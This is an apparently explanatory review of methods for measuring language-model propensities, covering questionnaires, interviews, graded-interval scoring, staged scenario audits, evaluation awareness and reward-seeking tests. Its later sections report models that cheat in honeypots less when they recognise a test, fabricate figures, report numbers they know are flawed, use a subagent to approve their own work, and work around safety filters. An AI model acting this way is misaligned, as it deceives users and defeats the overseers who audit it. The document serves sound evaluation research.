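Perhaps researchers have been using the wrong questionnaires. Even in people, a broad trait seldom correlates above about 0.20 with a specific action. At 0.20, a linear relationship with the trait accounts for only 4% of the variation in the action (0.20 squared). A model's Big Five scores could fail to predict its behaviour because such scores predict specific behaviour poorly in general.

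*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the Big Five with questions from the Theory of Planned Behavior. In that theory, people's intentions predict their actions, and those intentions depend on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The theory's questions name a specific action and setting. A Big Five item might cover whether the model is cautious, while a Theory of Planned Behavior item covers whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

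The researchers gave 11 models four tasks:

- In a card game that tests risk-taking, the model decides how many cards to turn over when some bring rewards and others penalties.
- In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, sees a conflicting opinion and answers again.
- In the honesty task, it answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on review.
- The last task is a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly a test taker associates social groups with stereotypes.

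The first three are volitional, meaning people can choose how to act in them. Implicit associations are largely automatic, so the researchers did not expect stated intentions to predict them in the same way.

Each model completed 54 versions of every task, with different system prompts, random seeds and levels of randomness. The questionnaire also had two forms, which presented opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The correlation shows whether a model acted more carefully in the versions where it had described itself as more careful. The researchers never told the models to be consistent, and did not tell them during the questionnaire that a task would follow.

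At first, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. On the three volitional tasks, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, which is within the human range. The best correlations for Big Five traits on these tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07. Of all 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about four, and two of the three went in the wrong direction.

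Individual models varied widely around the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −0.53, so it tended to do the opposite of what it had said. An evaluator who validated the questions on one model could be badly wrong about another from the same company.

### Common cause and priming

The researchers then gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, keeping the other settings the same. This is closer to normal use, where an agent rarely has its answers to a personality test in its context. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's behaviour matched between the two arrangements, across the versions of the task.

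| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one arrangement and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Most of the link remained for honesty, but it disappeared for sycophancy. For the card game, it had been weak from the start. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation across all the tasks. Qwen3 235B had looked almost as consistent as Haiku, but its correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

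Kocielnik and colleagues explain the pattern with two mechanisms. In the first, a common cause, something about the model shapes both its answers and its behaviour. If training has made the accounts agent defer to managers, for example, it may answer that it would approve a director's invoice without checking, and then do so a week later in another conversation. In the second, priming, the questionnaire itself changes the behaviour. The agent agrees with a statement about checking every invoice, and both the statement and the agent's answer stay in context. When an invoice arrives, the agent checks it, in line with that answer. If the evaluator deletes the questionnaire from the context, the link between answers and behaviour disappears.

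Sycophancy is a clear case of priming. The models described themselves similarly in both arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour changed. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation between behaviour in the two arrangements was −0.96: the versions in which it gave in least with the questionnaire were those in which it gave in most without it. An auditor who asked about sycophancy and tested it in one conversation could report that the model described itself accurately, when the questions had produced the result. A firm could use this effect deliberately by having its accounts agent answer a few questions about checking invoices before each session. The questions might improve the agent's work, but they would no longer be a measurement.

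The evidence for a common cause is harder to interpret. The weights were the same in all 54 versions, so training alone cannot explain why self-report and behaviour rose and fell together within one model. Something that varied between versions, such as the wording of the system prompt, must have affected both, perhaps because of tendencies created by training. Kocielnik and colleagues also call the honesty result provisional because the design of that questionnaire ruled out one of their checks.

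The implicit-bias result was stable but had the opposite sign. The more strongly a model said it intended to categorise people without bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to how people can strengthen a bias by trying to suppress it, and suggest that safety training changes what models say about bias more than it changes their associations. As with Jung and colleagues' sexism test, an evaluator who believed the model would reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

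The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 character descriptions, and the models' self-reports usually became more consistent between conversations. But no model that had lost the link between self-report and behaviour recovered it, and for honesty the link weakened from 0.53 to 0.38. This is also a reason for caution about Serapio-García and colleagues' results, because a character can make a model's answers more consistent without making them better predictors of its actions.

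Kocielnik and colleagues still think self-reports can help someone choose between models, because the models in their data that described themselves differently also behaved differently. Jung and colleagues found no such benefit for sexism or racism, so the benefit seems to depend on the trait and the test. Neither team studied agents that use tools over many steps, and most of the models in both studies are now well behind the best current models.

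### What an interview can add

A questionnaire covers only the questions somebody thought to include. An interviewer can also ask for examples, point out contradictions, push back, and notice what the model brings up unprompted. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a psychiatrist, automated interviews and an outside research group.

The psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early version of the model, in blocks of four to six hours, each within one conversation. The psychiatrist took a psychodynamic approach, in which the patient says whatever comes to mind and the therapist looks for hidden conflicts and habits. The psychiatrist found a relatively healthy personality with some neurotic traits, including exaggerated worry and compulsive compliance, and identified the model's main concerns as being alone and discontinuous, uncertainty about its identity,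 and a feeling that it had to perform to earn its worth.

The psychiatrist also wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts to provoke psychological defences, such as denial or excessive intellectualising, with another 75 as controls. A Claude model judged the replies and detected a defence in 2% of those from Mythos Preview, 15% of those from Claude Opus 4 and 4% of those from Opus 4.6. From all this, the assessment predicts that Mythos Preview will function well while suppressing distress about failure, and that it may be slightly rigid with users. Anthropic calls the work exploratory, and the card does not test these predictions against what the model does in ordinary use.

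The automated interviews were much broader but less deep. Claude Opus 4.6 conducted about 50 interviews with Mythos Preview on each of 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. Mythos Preview rated its own feelings as mildly negative in 43.2% of answers, neutral in 20.9% and mildly positive in 33.8%. It was consistently negative about abusive users and about having no say in its own training. Leading questions swayed it somewhat, though less than they swayed earlier models.

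The most useful interview result came from Eleos AI Research, an outside group that held 259 interviews with two intermediate versions of the model. One version spontaneously said it would write corporate positivity-speak only reluctantly. When Eleos tested this, the model wrote such text without protest if instructed to, but if told that the user did not care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, unlike other mundane ones. The interview produced a hypothesis that no standard questionnaire covers, and the experiment supported it.

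Interviewers can also lead a model into a role. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), Khadangi and colleagues treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients for up to four weeks. They first asked the models open questions about their past, fears and relationships, then gave them standard psychiatric questionnaires. By human standards, all three reached the threshold for several disorders, and Gemini's results were severe. Grok and Gemini described their training as a traumatic childhood with strict parents.

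The format made a large difference. When the researchers presented a whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised it and reported few symptoms, but they could report many when asked one item at a time in the style of therapy. A person may also report more symptoms in a sympathetic conversation, so this difference does not prove that the answers were meaningless. But on the role-play view, a therapist's opening question would prompt a model to describe a troubled childhood whether or not it had anything resembling trauma.

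### Have later models learned the approved answers?

Critics of the welfare interviews have the opposite suspicion about Mythos Preview's calm answers. They argue that later Claude models have learned which answers their developer approves of. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's statements about itself closely matched the section on Claude's nature in the constitution, the document Anthropic trains it to fit. Claude models also began to rate their own situation much more favourably with Opus 4.5, the first model for which the constitution was a large part of training. Anthropic notes that the two changes coincided but has not shown that the training caused the higher ratings.

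The wording of some answers also suggests rehearsal. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 questions about its circumstances, 54% of its replies began with "This is a question I". Mythos Preview, like the later Mythos 5.1, raised the problem of its training unprompted, doing so in 83% of its interviews. When asked to explain, it usually added that Anthropic had a stake in its answers.

Anthropic reports some evidence on the other side. No five-word phrase appeared in more than 8% of Mythos Preview's replies to the same questions, and the model's positions were more consistent than those of earlier models. However, thorough training would also make answers more consistent and harder to sway, and it could teach a model to express one approved view in different words. Such training could also explain the fall in psychological defences from 15% to 2%. Anthropic acknowledges that the reliability of self-reports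 "remains highly uncertain."

Neither a questionnaire nor an interview can settle this, because both collect only the model's descriptions of itself. Suppose training has taught the accounts agent to describe itself as careful. The same training may have made it careful with payments, or it may have changed only the description. Either way, the agent will choose "strongly agree" on the questionnaire and give an interviewer thoughtful examples. People also learn how to talk about themselves, but psychologists can check a questionnaire against the behaviour of thousands of people. Nobody can train a person's self-description as directly as a developer can train a model's. To find out whether a model's report depends on the internal state it describes, researchers need to change that state and see whether the report changes.

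A trained way of talking is still a disposition, and in a companion chatbot it may be most of what matters to the user. But it is misleading to label it as a broader trait, such as carefulness, that should also show in what the agent does. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's stated task preferences were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks, they only weakly predicted which ones it chose. The model tended to say that it liked creative and complex work, but did not choose it over concrete and simple work.

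## Measuring tendencies on a graded scale

Since an agent's reports of its own habits predict its behaviour so poorly, an evaluator can instead give it decisions that a bad habit would spoil. Measuring a tendency from those decisions requires a different model from the one used for ability. More ability never hurts, so the model for ability only needs a curve on which success rises with ability. For example, a bookkeeping agent that improves at arithmetic will not start failing invoices it used to get right. But an agent can have too little caution and pay forged invoices, or too much and delay everyone's wages over a typing error in one timesheet. Because the best level of caution is somewhere in the middle, the curve for caution has to rise and then fall.

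Romero-Alvarado and colleagues showed that tendencies such as risk aversion can affect task scores. They also built a two-sided model, in which they grade each decision by how strong a bias would have to be before an agent got the decision wrong. A stronger bias needs a larger incentive to overcome it, so this grading is close to what Voudouris and colleagues ask for when they define a propensity by how behaviour changes with incentives.

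### An interval in place of a difficulty

The scale runs from −3 to +3, and 0 means no bias. For risk, an agent at −3 always goes for the biggest prize, whatever the odds, and an agent at +3 always takes the safest option. Each item has a lower and an upper limit instead of a single difficulty. An agent whose level lies between these limits should get the item right at least half the time.

In one item, an agent must choose which of three cars to buy. The red car does 19.2 miles per gallon, the blue one 14.9 and the yellow one 21.2, so yellow is the right answer. On a scale of preference for red over blue, the item's interval is [−2, 2], so only an agent with an extreme preference for either colour should get it wrong.

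Describing each item with a single number, such as the midpoint of its interval, would hide how much colour preference affects success on it. An arithmetic problem unrelated to colour has an unlimited interval, and a choice that only a perfectly neutral agent would get right has the interval [0, 0], but both have a midpoint of 0.

The language model GPT-4.1 assigned the intervals using a written rubric. Starting from 0, it estimated whether an agent at −1 would choose the right option more than half the time, then an agent at −2, and so on until the answer was no. It then repeated the process upwards from 0. The interval therefore depends on the item's content, as a demand level does in ADeLe, and not on which systems failed the item.

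### Two curves multiplied together

The model uses the same S-shaped logistic function as item response theory, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Write θ for the agent's level, b_l and b_u for the item's lower and upper limits, and a for the slope, which sets how sharply success changes near a limit. One curve, σ(a(θ − b_l)), rises as the agent moves above the lower limit. A second, σ(a(b_u − θ)), falls as it moves past the upper one. Their product is a hill:

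$$\sigma(a(\theta - b_l)) \cdot \sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to more tendencies. In one example, an agent whose goal is to maximise expected value chooses between $100 for certain and a 50% chance of $220. The gamble is the right answer because it is worth $110 on average. A risk-seeking agent will take it, a mildly risk-averse one might, and a strongly risk-averse one will not, so the interval on the seven-level scale is [−3, 1].

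With a slope of 1, the product at the centre of this interval is only σ(2)² ≈ 0.78. An agent in the ideal position would fail more than a fifth of the time. Narrow intervals are worse, since the product for [0, 1] never gets above 0.39. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct this by steepening the curves when the interval is narrow and then dividing by the height of the peak:

$$P = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l)) \cdot \sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u - b_l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

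Here r is half the width of the interval. For the lottery r is 2, so a′ = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and the divisor is σ(3.30)² ≈ 0.93.

| Agent's level θ | Rising curve | Falling curve | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (centre of the interval) | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 (upper limit) | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 3 (extreme risk aversion) | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.04 |

With a slope of 1, the probability at either limit stays between 0.50 and 0.57 however wide the interval is. A limit can therefore be read much like a difficulty in item response theory, as the point where success and failure are about equally likely.

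The formula also gives 0.54 at θ = −3, which is odd, because no amount of recklessness should make an agent turn down a good gamble. The formula treats −3 as a real limit, but it is only where the scale stops. Moving a limit out to infinity removes the problem. The half-width r then grows without bound, a′ shrinks back to a, and both the divisor and the curve for that limit become 1. Removing the upper limit in this way leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)), the ordinary ability curve with difficulty b_l, so in this model an ability is a tendency that nobody can have too much of.

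### Finding the agent's level

To estimate θ, a computer looks for the value that makes the agent's actual answers most probable. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it maximises

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \left[\, y_i \log P_i(\theta) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - P_i(\theta)) \,\right]$$

As an example, the lottery can be paired with a funding question from the risk benchmark, in which a researcher can choose $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The right answer is the certain $500, and the question's interval is [−1, 3]. An agent that gets both items right has an estimated level of 0. An agent that takes both gambles passes the lottery but fails the funding question, so its estimated level is about −2. An agent that fails only the lottery has an estimated level of about +2.

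An agent that fails both items cannot be placed on the scale, because two failures are most probable at the far extremes and equally probable at either one. In an ability test, a wrong answer always lowers the estimate, but here the effect of a failure depends on the other items. In practice, estimates occasionally fall far outside the scale. Under one prompt, OpenAI's older model o1 was estimated at −13.7 on a scale that stops at −3, with a standard error of 393.

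A more serious problem is that the calculation records only whether the answer was right. Choosing a certain $400 over a certain $500 is a mistake that involves no risk, yet it shifts the estimate towards "risk-seeking" exactly as far as choosing the 75.2% chance does. The estimate therefore measures tendency only if the model is competent enough not to fail for other reasons.

### Twelve models under seven prompts

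The four benchmarks have 1,412 items in total and cover risk aversion, introversion, ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge) and the preference for red or blue. The colour preference is an invented trait with no counterpart in psychology. The twelve models tested were GPT-4o, o1 and ten open-weight models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. All are well behind the current best models.

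Each model answered every item eight times, once with no system prompt and once under each of seven graded prompts. For risk, the prompts ranged from an "absolute and unconditional preference for certainty and avoiding risk" at +3 to the opposite extreme at −3, with strong, mild and neutral versions in between. Because the researchers knew the direction and strength of each prompt, they could check whether the estimate moved accordingly.

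The models' tendencies usually tracked the level a prompt asked for. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured this steerability as the correlation between the requested level and the level the model reached, and it was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. Introversion was the exception, with only four of the twelve models reaching 0.9. Nvidia's Nemotron had a correlation of 0.12, largely because the strongest introversion prompt put it at +2.74, near the extraverted end. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe this as resistance to the prompt, but three other models also scored on the extraverted side under the same prompt, so its wording may be at fault.

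Without a prompt, the models differed a good deal. Gemma 3 (1.11) and Llama 3.2 (1.28) preferred red. On risk, a small DeepSeek model was fairly cautious (1.10), while Llama 3.2 was extremely risk-seeking (−2.79).

I would not take that last figure at face value. Llama 3.2's level was 1.33 with the neutral prompt but −0.27 when the prompt told it to be as risk-seeking as possible, so it apparently took far less risk when told to seek it. It is the smallest model in the study, with 3 billion parameters, and its arithmetic may be weak enough to produce wrong answers that look like recklessness. GPT-4o and o1 both had default levels of −1.34 on risk, but the fit statistic for those estimates was about zero, meaning the fitted level explained almost none of the pattern in their answers. The prompted estimates mostly fit better. The method seems good at detecting a tendency that a prompt has just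 induced, but less good at describing the mild, mixed habits a model has by default, which a buyer would want to know about.

### What the intervals add to prediction

*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the UK AI Security Institute, proposes judging research on propensities by how well it predicts behaviour in settings held back from the analysis. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran a version of this test by training programs to predict which questions a model would get right, first from the 18 ADeLe ratings of each question's demands, then from those ratings plus the question's propensity intervals.

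They scored the predictions by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as Zhou and colleagues did for ADeLe. AUROC measures how often a program ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5.

The first test used 360 questions, each with a passage of text attached. Half could not be answered from the passage, so a habit of answering anyway would lead to errors. Adding the interval for this habit, called ultracrepidarianism, raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69. Replacing the two limits of each interval with its midpoint gave worse predictions in all six comparisons, five of them statistically significant, which supports using both limits.

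The second test is more demanding because its questions came from six existing benchmarks, including the SAT, the LSAT and a civil service exam, none of which was designed to measure a tendency.

| Questions to predict | Average change in AUROC | p-value | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from benchmarks used in training | +0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
| Questions from a benchmark left out of training | +0.019 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

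There was no detectable gain on familiar benchmarks and only a very small one on unseen benchmarks, though the latter is unlikely to be due to chance. Out of 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the program would put about 19 more in the correct order, too few for anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent to notice.

The result is still some evidence, since exams leave little room for a tendency to matter. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect larger effects in long tasks and social settings but have not yet tested this. The program received each question's rated interval, not the model's estimated θ, so the gain shows that the ratings carry information but not how much the estimated levels would add.

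### Twenty-eight scales

Four tendencies, one of them a preference for red, are not enough to describe an agent. In October 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which shares several authors with the earlier study, released materials for 28 tendencies in five clusters. The clusters are ordered loosely from what the team considers closest to an agent's core to what is furthest from it.

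| Cluster | Propensities |
|---|---|
| Survival | Risk aversion, temporal discounting (valuing a reward less if it comes later) |
| Needs | Intrinsic motivation, and the needs for affiliation, achievement and power |
| Personality | The Big Five |
| Influence | Cooperativeness, competitiveness, altruism, narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy, ultracrepidarianism |
| Values | Universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction |

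Experts in AI and psychology wrote a rubric for each tendency, with examples at every level. At one end of the cooperativeness rubric, for example, an agent running a power grid would rather lose its whole sector than connect to a neighbour's, and at the other end an agent opens a bio-lab's airlock because someone asked it to cooperate.

GPT-4o then wrote 8,376 items from the rubrics, set in contexts such as cybersecurity, hiring and financial advice. Each has three options: the right one, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for some unrelated reason. GPT-4o aimed each item at the boundary between two neighbouring levels. An item meant to catch agents at +3 but not at +2, for example, has the intended interval [−3, 2]. Every intended interval reaches one end of the scale, so no single item is meant to catch both too much and too little, as the question about the cars was, and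 an evaluator has to combine items to make the scale two-sided.

A second model, GPT-5.1, used the rubric to assign an interval to each finished item without seeing the intended one. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of items, and both limits were within one level of the intended limits for 83.2%.

The comparison shows that GPT-5.1 nearly always recognised the direction of the bias, but it is poor evidence that two models agree on how strong a bias each item detects. Each side of the scale has three intended intervals, each used for the same number of items. For biases towards the positive end, they are [−3, 0], [−3, 1] and [−3, 2]. A rater that identified only the direction of each item's bias, and always gave the middle interval for that side, would match the intended interval exactly a third of the time and be within one level every time. GPT-5.1 did worse on both measures.

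Agreement was lowest for the items designed to detect the mildest biases. GPT-5.1 matched only 8.8% of the [−3, 0] intervals and 7.7% of the [0, 3] ones, and tended to extend them past 0. The rubrics may partly explain this. They define the interval as the levels at which an agent still succeeds and give the tasks listed under +1 an upper limit of +1, but they also state that an agent will fail those tasks once its bias reaches +1. GPT-4o's instructions set the limit one level lower. Exact agreement ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy, though some scales have 420 items and conformity has only 48.

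Nobody has yet used the battery to place an AI system on any of the 28 scales. The paper acknowledges this, and also that it has no ground truth for the intervals. According to the paper, researchers will learn whether the rubrics are useful by using them to predict behaviour.

### Objections to the scales

Language models did most of the writing and rating of the items, so every check could miss a misunderstanding they share. Both studies partly address this problem. People wrote the battery's rubrics, its rater could not see the intended intervals, and four researchers from the earlier study reviewed its items. The strongest evidence against the concern comes from existing exams, whose questions the researchers did not write, but a language model rated those too, and the gain was tiny. The battery's paper lists circularity among the problems the researchers tried to avoid but could not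 rule out.

Relying on prompts to create tendencies is harder to defend. The prompt for strong risk aversion was an instruction to take the safer option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much on average. A model that follows this rule will look risk-averse, but the test then measures how well it follows instructions. Prompting is a fair way to check the test against a known tendency, but it does not show that a tendency acquired in training would behave the same way.

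In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits in three models, one trait at a time, by several methods, and recorded what happened to the other 23. The side effects of a system prompt only partly resembled those of fine-tuning on examples, with a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. The side effects of fine-tuning a different model were a closer match, at 0.71. So an accounts agent made cautious by a prompt is a rough stand-in for one made cautious by training. Each combination was run only once, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do report unprompted levels, which are the right thing to measure, but those are their least reliable estimates.

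Multiple-choice tests share a problem with questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a Big Five test and a set of risk measures that included choices between gambles. Suppose a model averages 4 out of 5 on statements such as "I worry about things" and also 4 on statements such as "I keep my cool". Because these statements describe opposite tendencies, half the difference between the averages reflects the trait, which here is zero. Both averages are above the midpoint of 3 because the model tends to agree with any statement. On the Big Five, this kind of habit accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. With gambles, the equivalent habit is preferring option B whatever it contains.

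Meyer and colleagues recommend items on which the trait and the habit pull in opposite directions. The battery partly does this, because half its items penalise one direction of bias and half penalise the other. If the order of the options is also mixed, an agent that always picks the first one will fail items in both halves, so it should not be given a strong but spurious tendency. It could still be given a meaningless level near the middle. An evaluator could check for this by shuffling the options and repeating the test.

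Shuffling would not make the choices realistic, because an agent that handles accounts rarely faces a temptation laid out as three labelled options with the payoffs worked out. The researchers who built the battery acknowledge that their work covers only static models, and they want others to study agents, including whether a tendency holds steady over a conversation.

Most of the battery's constructs come from human psychology, although its developers warn that human terms can narrow what researchers look for and suggest false causes. They separate the need for power from the value of power because psychologists do, but say that nobody has shown the distinction holds for artificial agents. Hunter and colleagues' results support these concerns. Correlations between traits in people predicted the side effects of fine-tuning only weakly, at about 0.32. Training models to be more cooperative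 made them less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the reverse of what human psychology would suggest. Three clusters of traits also accounted for about half of the variation in their data, so 28 scales may measure far fewer than 28 distinct constructs.

Even with perfect items, a single θ could not separate an agent that is moderately cautious everywhere from one that is reckless when the odds look good and timid when they look bad. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that a second number per agent might help. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) already uses two. It fits a curve to each model's decisions on a five-step scale of risk, then takes the curve's average height as the model's attitude and its slope as the model's sensitivity to information about the situation. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues,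 2026) sets aside the overall level and measures how much each of 12 features of a situation, such as a threat to replace the AI, shifts the odds of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces.

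## Watching agents in staged situations

Scenario tests try to present a temptation as an agent would meet it at work, partway through a job and with no sign that its character is being tested. To find out whether the accounts agent hides its mistakes, an evaluator could give it a month of invoices, arrange for one of its payments to reach the wrong supplier, and have a simulated manager ask it to confirm that everything went smoothly. The agent won't act the same way every time, so the evaluator repeats the scenario. A person or another language model then reads each transcript and judges whether the agent hid the error. If it did so in 12 of 200 runs, the rate is 6%.

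Anthropic describes a real test of this kind in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. The model has to analyse data with a small program that handles faulty data badly, for example by counting a broken measurement as zero, which distorts the averages. An honest agent would correct the result or tell the user about the flaw. When the model failed, it had usually noticed that the program's logic was questionable but reported the numbers anyway. Somebody has to read the transcripts to distinguish this from missing the flaw, because both count as failures.

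### How an audit scores traits

Most of the trait scores in the card come from an automated audit based on about 1,450 scenario descriptions, largely written by hand. One language model, the investigator, plays out each scenario twice with the model under study. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent the results of tool commands, connect the model to real tools on an isolated computer, or go back and try a different approach. A second model, the judge, scores each of the roughly 2,900 sessions on several dozen traits, with a maximum score of 10 for each trait.

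The figures for lying come from a separate test, MASK, which first establishes what the model believes and then has a user or a system prompt push it to say otherwise.

| Trait | What the evaluators look for | Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | Statements that contradict the model's own belief | Lied in 3.1% of cases, down from 13.3% |
| Sycophancy | Excessive praise, or approval of bad ideas, that nobody asked for | Lower |
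| Deceiving users on instruction | Obeying a system prompt that tells it, for example, to pose as a human | Somewhat higher, but still rare |
| Risky behaviour on its own initiative | Probing its permissions, contacting outsiders, protecting itself | Mostly lower, with many scores near the minimum |

The honesty results reflect more than one trait. Sonnet 5 had the lowest MASK lying rate of the Claude models compared, yet it was more likely than its predecessor to deceive users when a system prompt told it to. During training, it also made up missing information increasingly often. When asked for the price of three water heaters as a single figure, with no way to look anything up, it reasoned back and forth and then answered "$8,400.00". An evaluator could therefore report that honesty had improved or worsened, depending on the scenarios used.

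One of Anthropic's concerns was that the model sometimes bypassed human approval, for example by using a subagent it had created to approve its own work. This was rare, but slightly more common than in more capable Claude models.

The audit's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The judge scores every session on every trait, even checking a conversation about personal finances for political propaganda, so the average depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. The comparisons are valid only if the test stays the same. Anthropic had changed the investigator since its tests of Mythos 5, so it did not compare the two models' audit scores. Most of the bad behaviour also appeared only after the investigator had worked to bring it out, so the scores do not estimate how often an ordinary user would see it.

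### When the agent recognises the test

A model that recognises a scenario as a test may behave better than it otherwise would. This problem, called evaluation awareness, was already serious in 2025. Anthropic withheld full results from three sets of scenarios that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes (quoted in Willison, 2025). It explained that the model often wrote that it was probably in a test, and that it expected the model also recognised the scenarios when it didn't say so.

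Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested in about 6% of audit transcripts, significantly more than earlier models, and mostly in the most extreme scenarios. In one blatant fraud scenario, its reasoning mentioned "a simulated environment for an AI agent evaluation." Because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, Anthropic also used probes to look for signs of awareness in the activations, and asked the model after each transcript how likely it was that the situation had been a test. It then checked how well each method separated audit sessions from real programming sessions inside the company.

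Both measures easily picked out scenarios in which the investigator had invented everything, including the tool results, but they disagreed about more realistic ones. The probes could not distinguish real sessions from scenarios built out of them, while the model's own ratings could to some extent. The ratings did not pick out invented scenarios that used real coding tools. Part of the disagreement arises because Anthropic compared the two kinds of scenario with different real sessions. Anthropic concludes that building scenarios from real transcripts makes them more realistic, but such transcripts may not exist for every high-stakes situation.

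Anthropic calls the level of awareness "concerningly high" but writes that it has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. The measurements above support the first statement better than the second, because they show whether Sonnet 5 can tell a test from real use, not how that changes its behavior.

A small experiment on a later model suggests that the effects can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% with one extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

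Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. This fits the idea that it avoids recognisable traps more than it avoids cheating. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The extra line may also have acted as a hint to behave well, not only as information about being in a test.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The honeypot result therefore concerns the same model whose sense of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

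### What a low rate can mean

Suppose the accounts agent hides its mistake in 10 of 1,000 staged runs, a rate of 1%. If it recognised 900 of the runs as tests and was honest in all of those, the 10 cover-ups happened in the 100 runs it took to be real, and its rate there was 10%. In general, if q is the share of runs that the agent recognises, the observed rate is

$$r = q\,r_{\text{test}} + (1 - q)\,r_{\text{real}}$$

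where r_test is its rate of bad behaviour when it thinks it is in a test and r_real is its rate when it doesn't. If the agent recognised only 6% of the runs and was honest in all of them, r_real would be 1.06%, and nobody would need to worry about the difference. But the 6% for Sonnet 5 counts only the transcripts in which the model wrote down its suspicion, so the true share could be much higher.

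Two other problems make the correction harder. Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion mostly in extreme scenarios, so evaluators may know least about the behaviour that worries them most. Awareness could also make a model behave worse, for example if it decides that the scenario is a game in which nobody can get hurt. Testers would want a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, because the model could then recognise every scenario without spoiling the results.

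A low rate can also mean that the behaviour is rare. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An audit of 2,900 sessions would probably miss something that rare unless its scenarios made the behaviour more likely. Records of real use avoid much of the problem of staging, but they only show how the model behaved in situations that happened to arise.

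### Whom the model serves

A model may behave well in every test only because it expects a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker acts the same as a model that aims to follow the developer's intentions. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to create situations where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developer wants.

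Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used training to change the model's beliefs about what graders and users want. Stating these preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models can treat such a prompt as a test, as GPT-5.5 did when it chose the style of code that users wanted over the one the grader was said to prefer. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, describing a world in which, for example, graders reward single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. The two work equally well in Python, so the model has no other reason to prefer either. The documents covered only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the model could not simply imitate behavior described in them.

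A second copy of the model learned the opposite: graders like double quotation marks and users like single ones. Both beliefs are necessary, because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing, and adopt the style to please them. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

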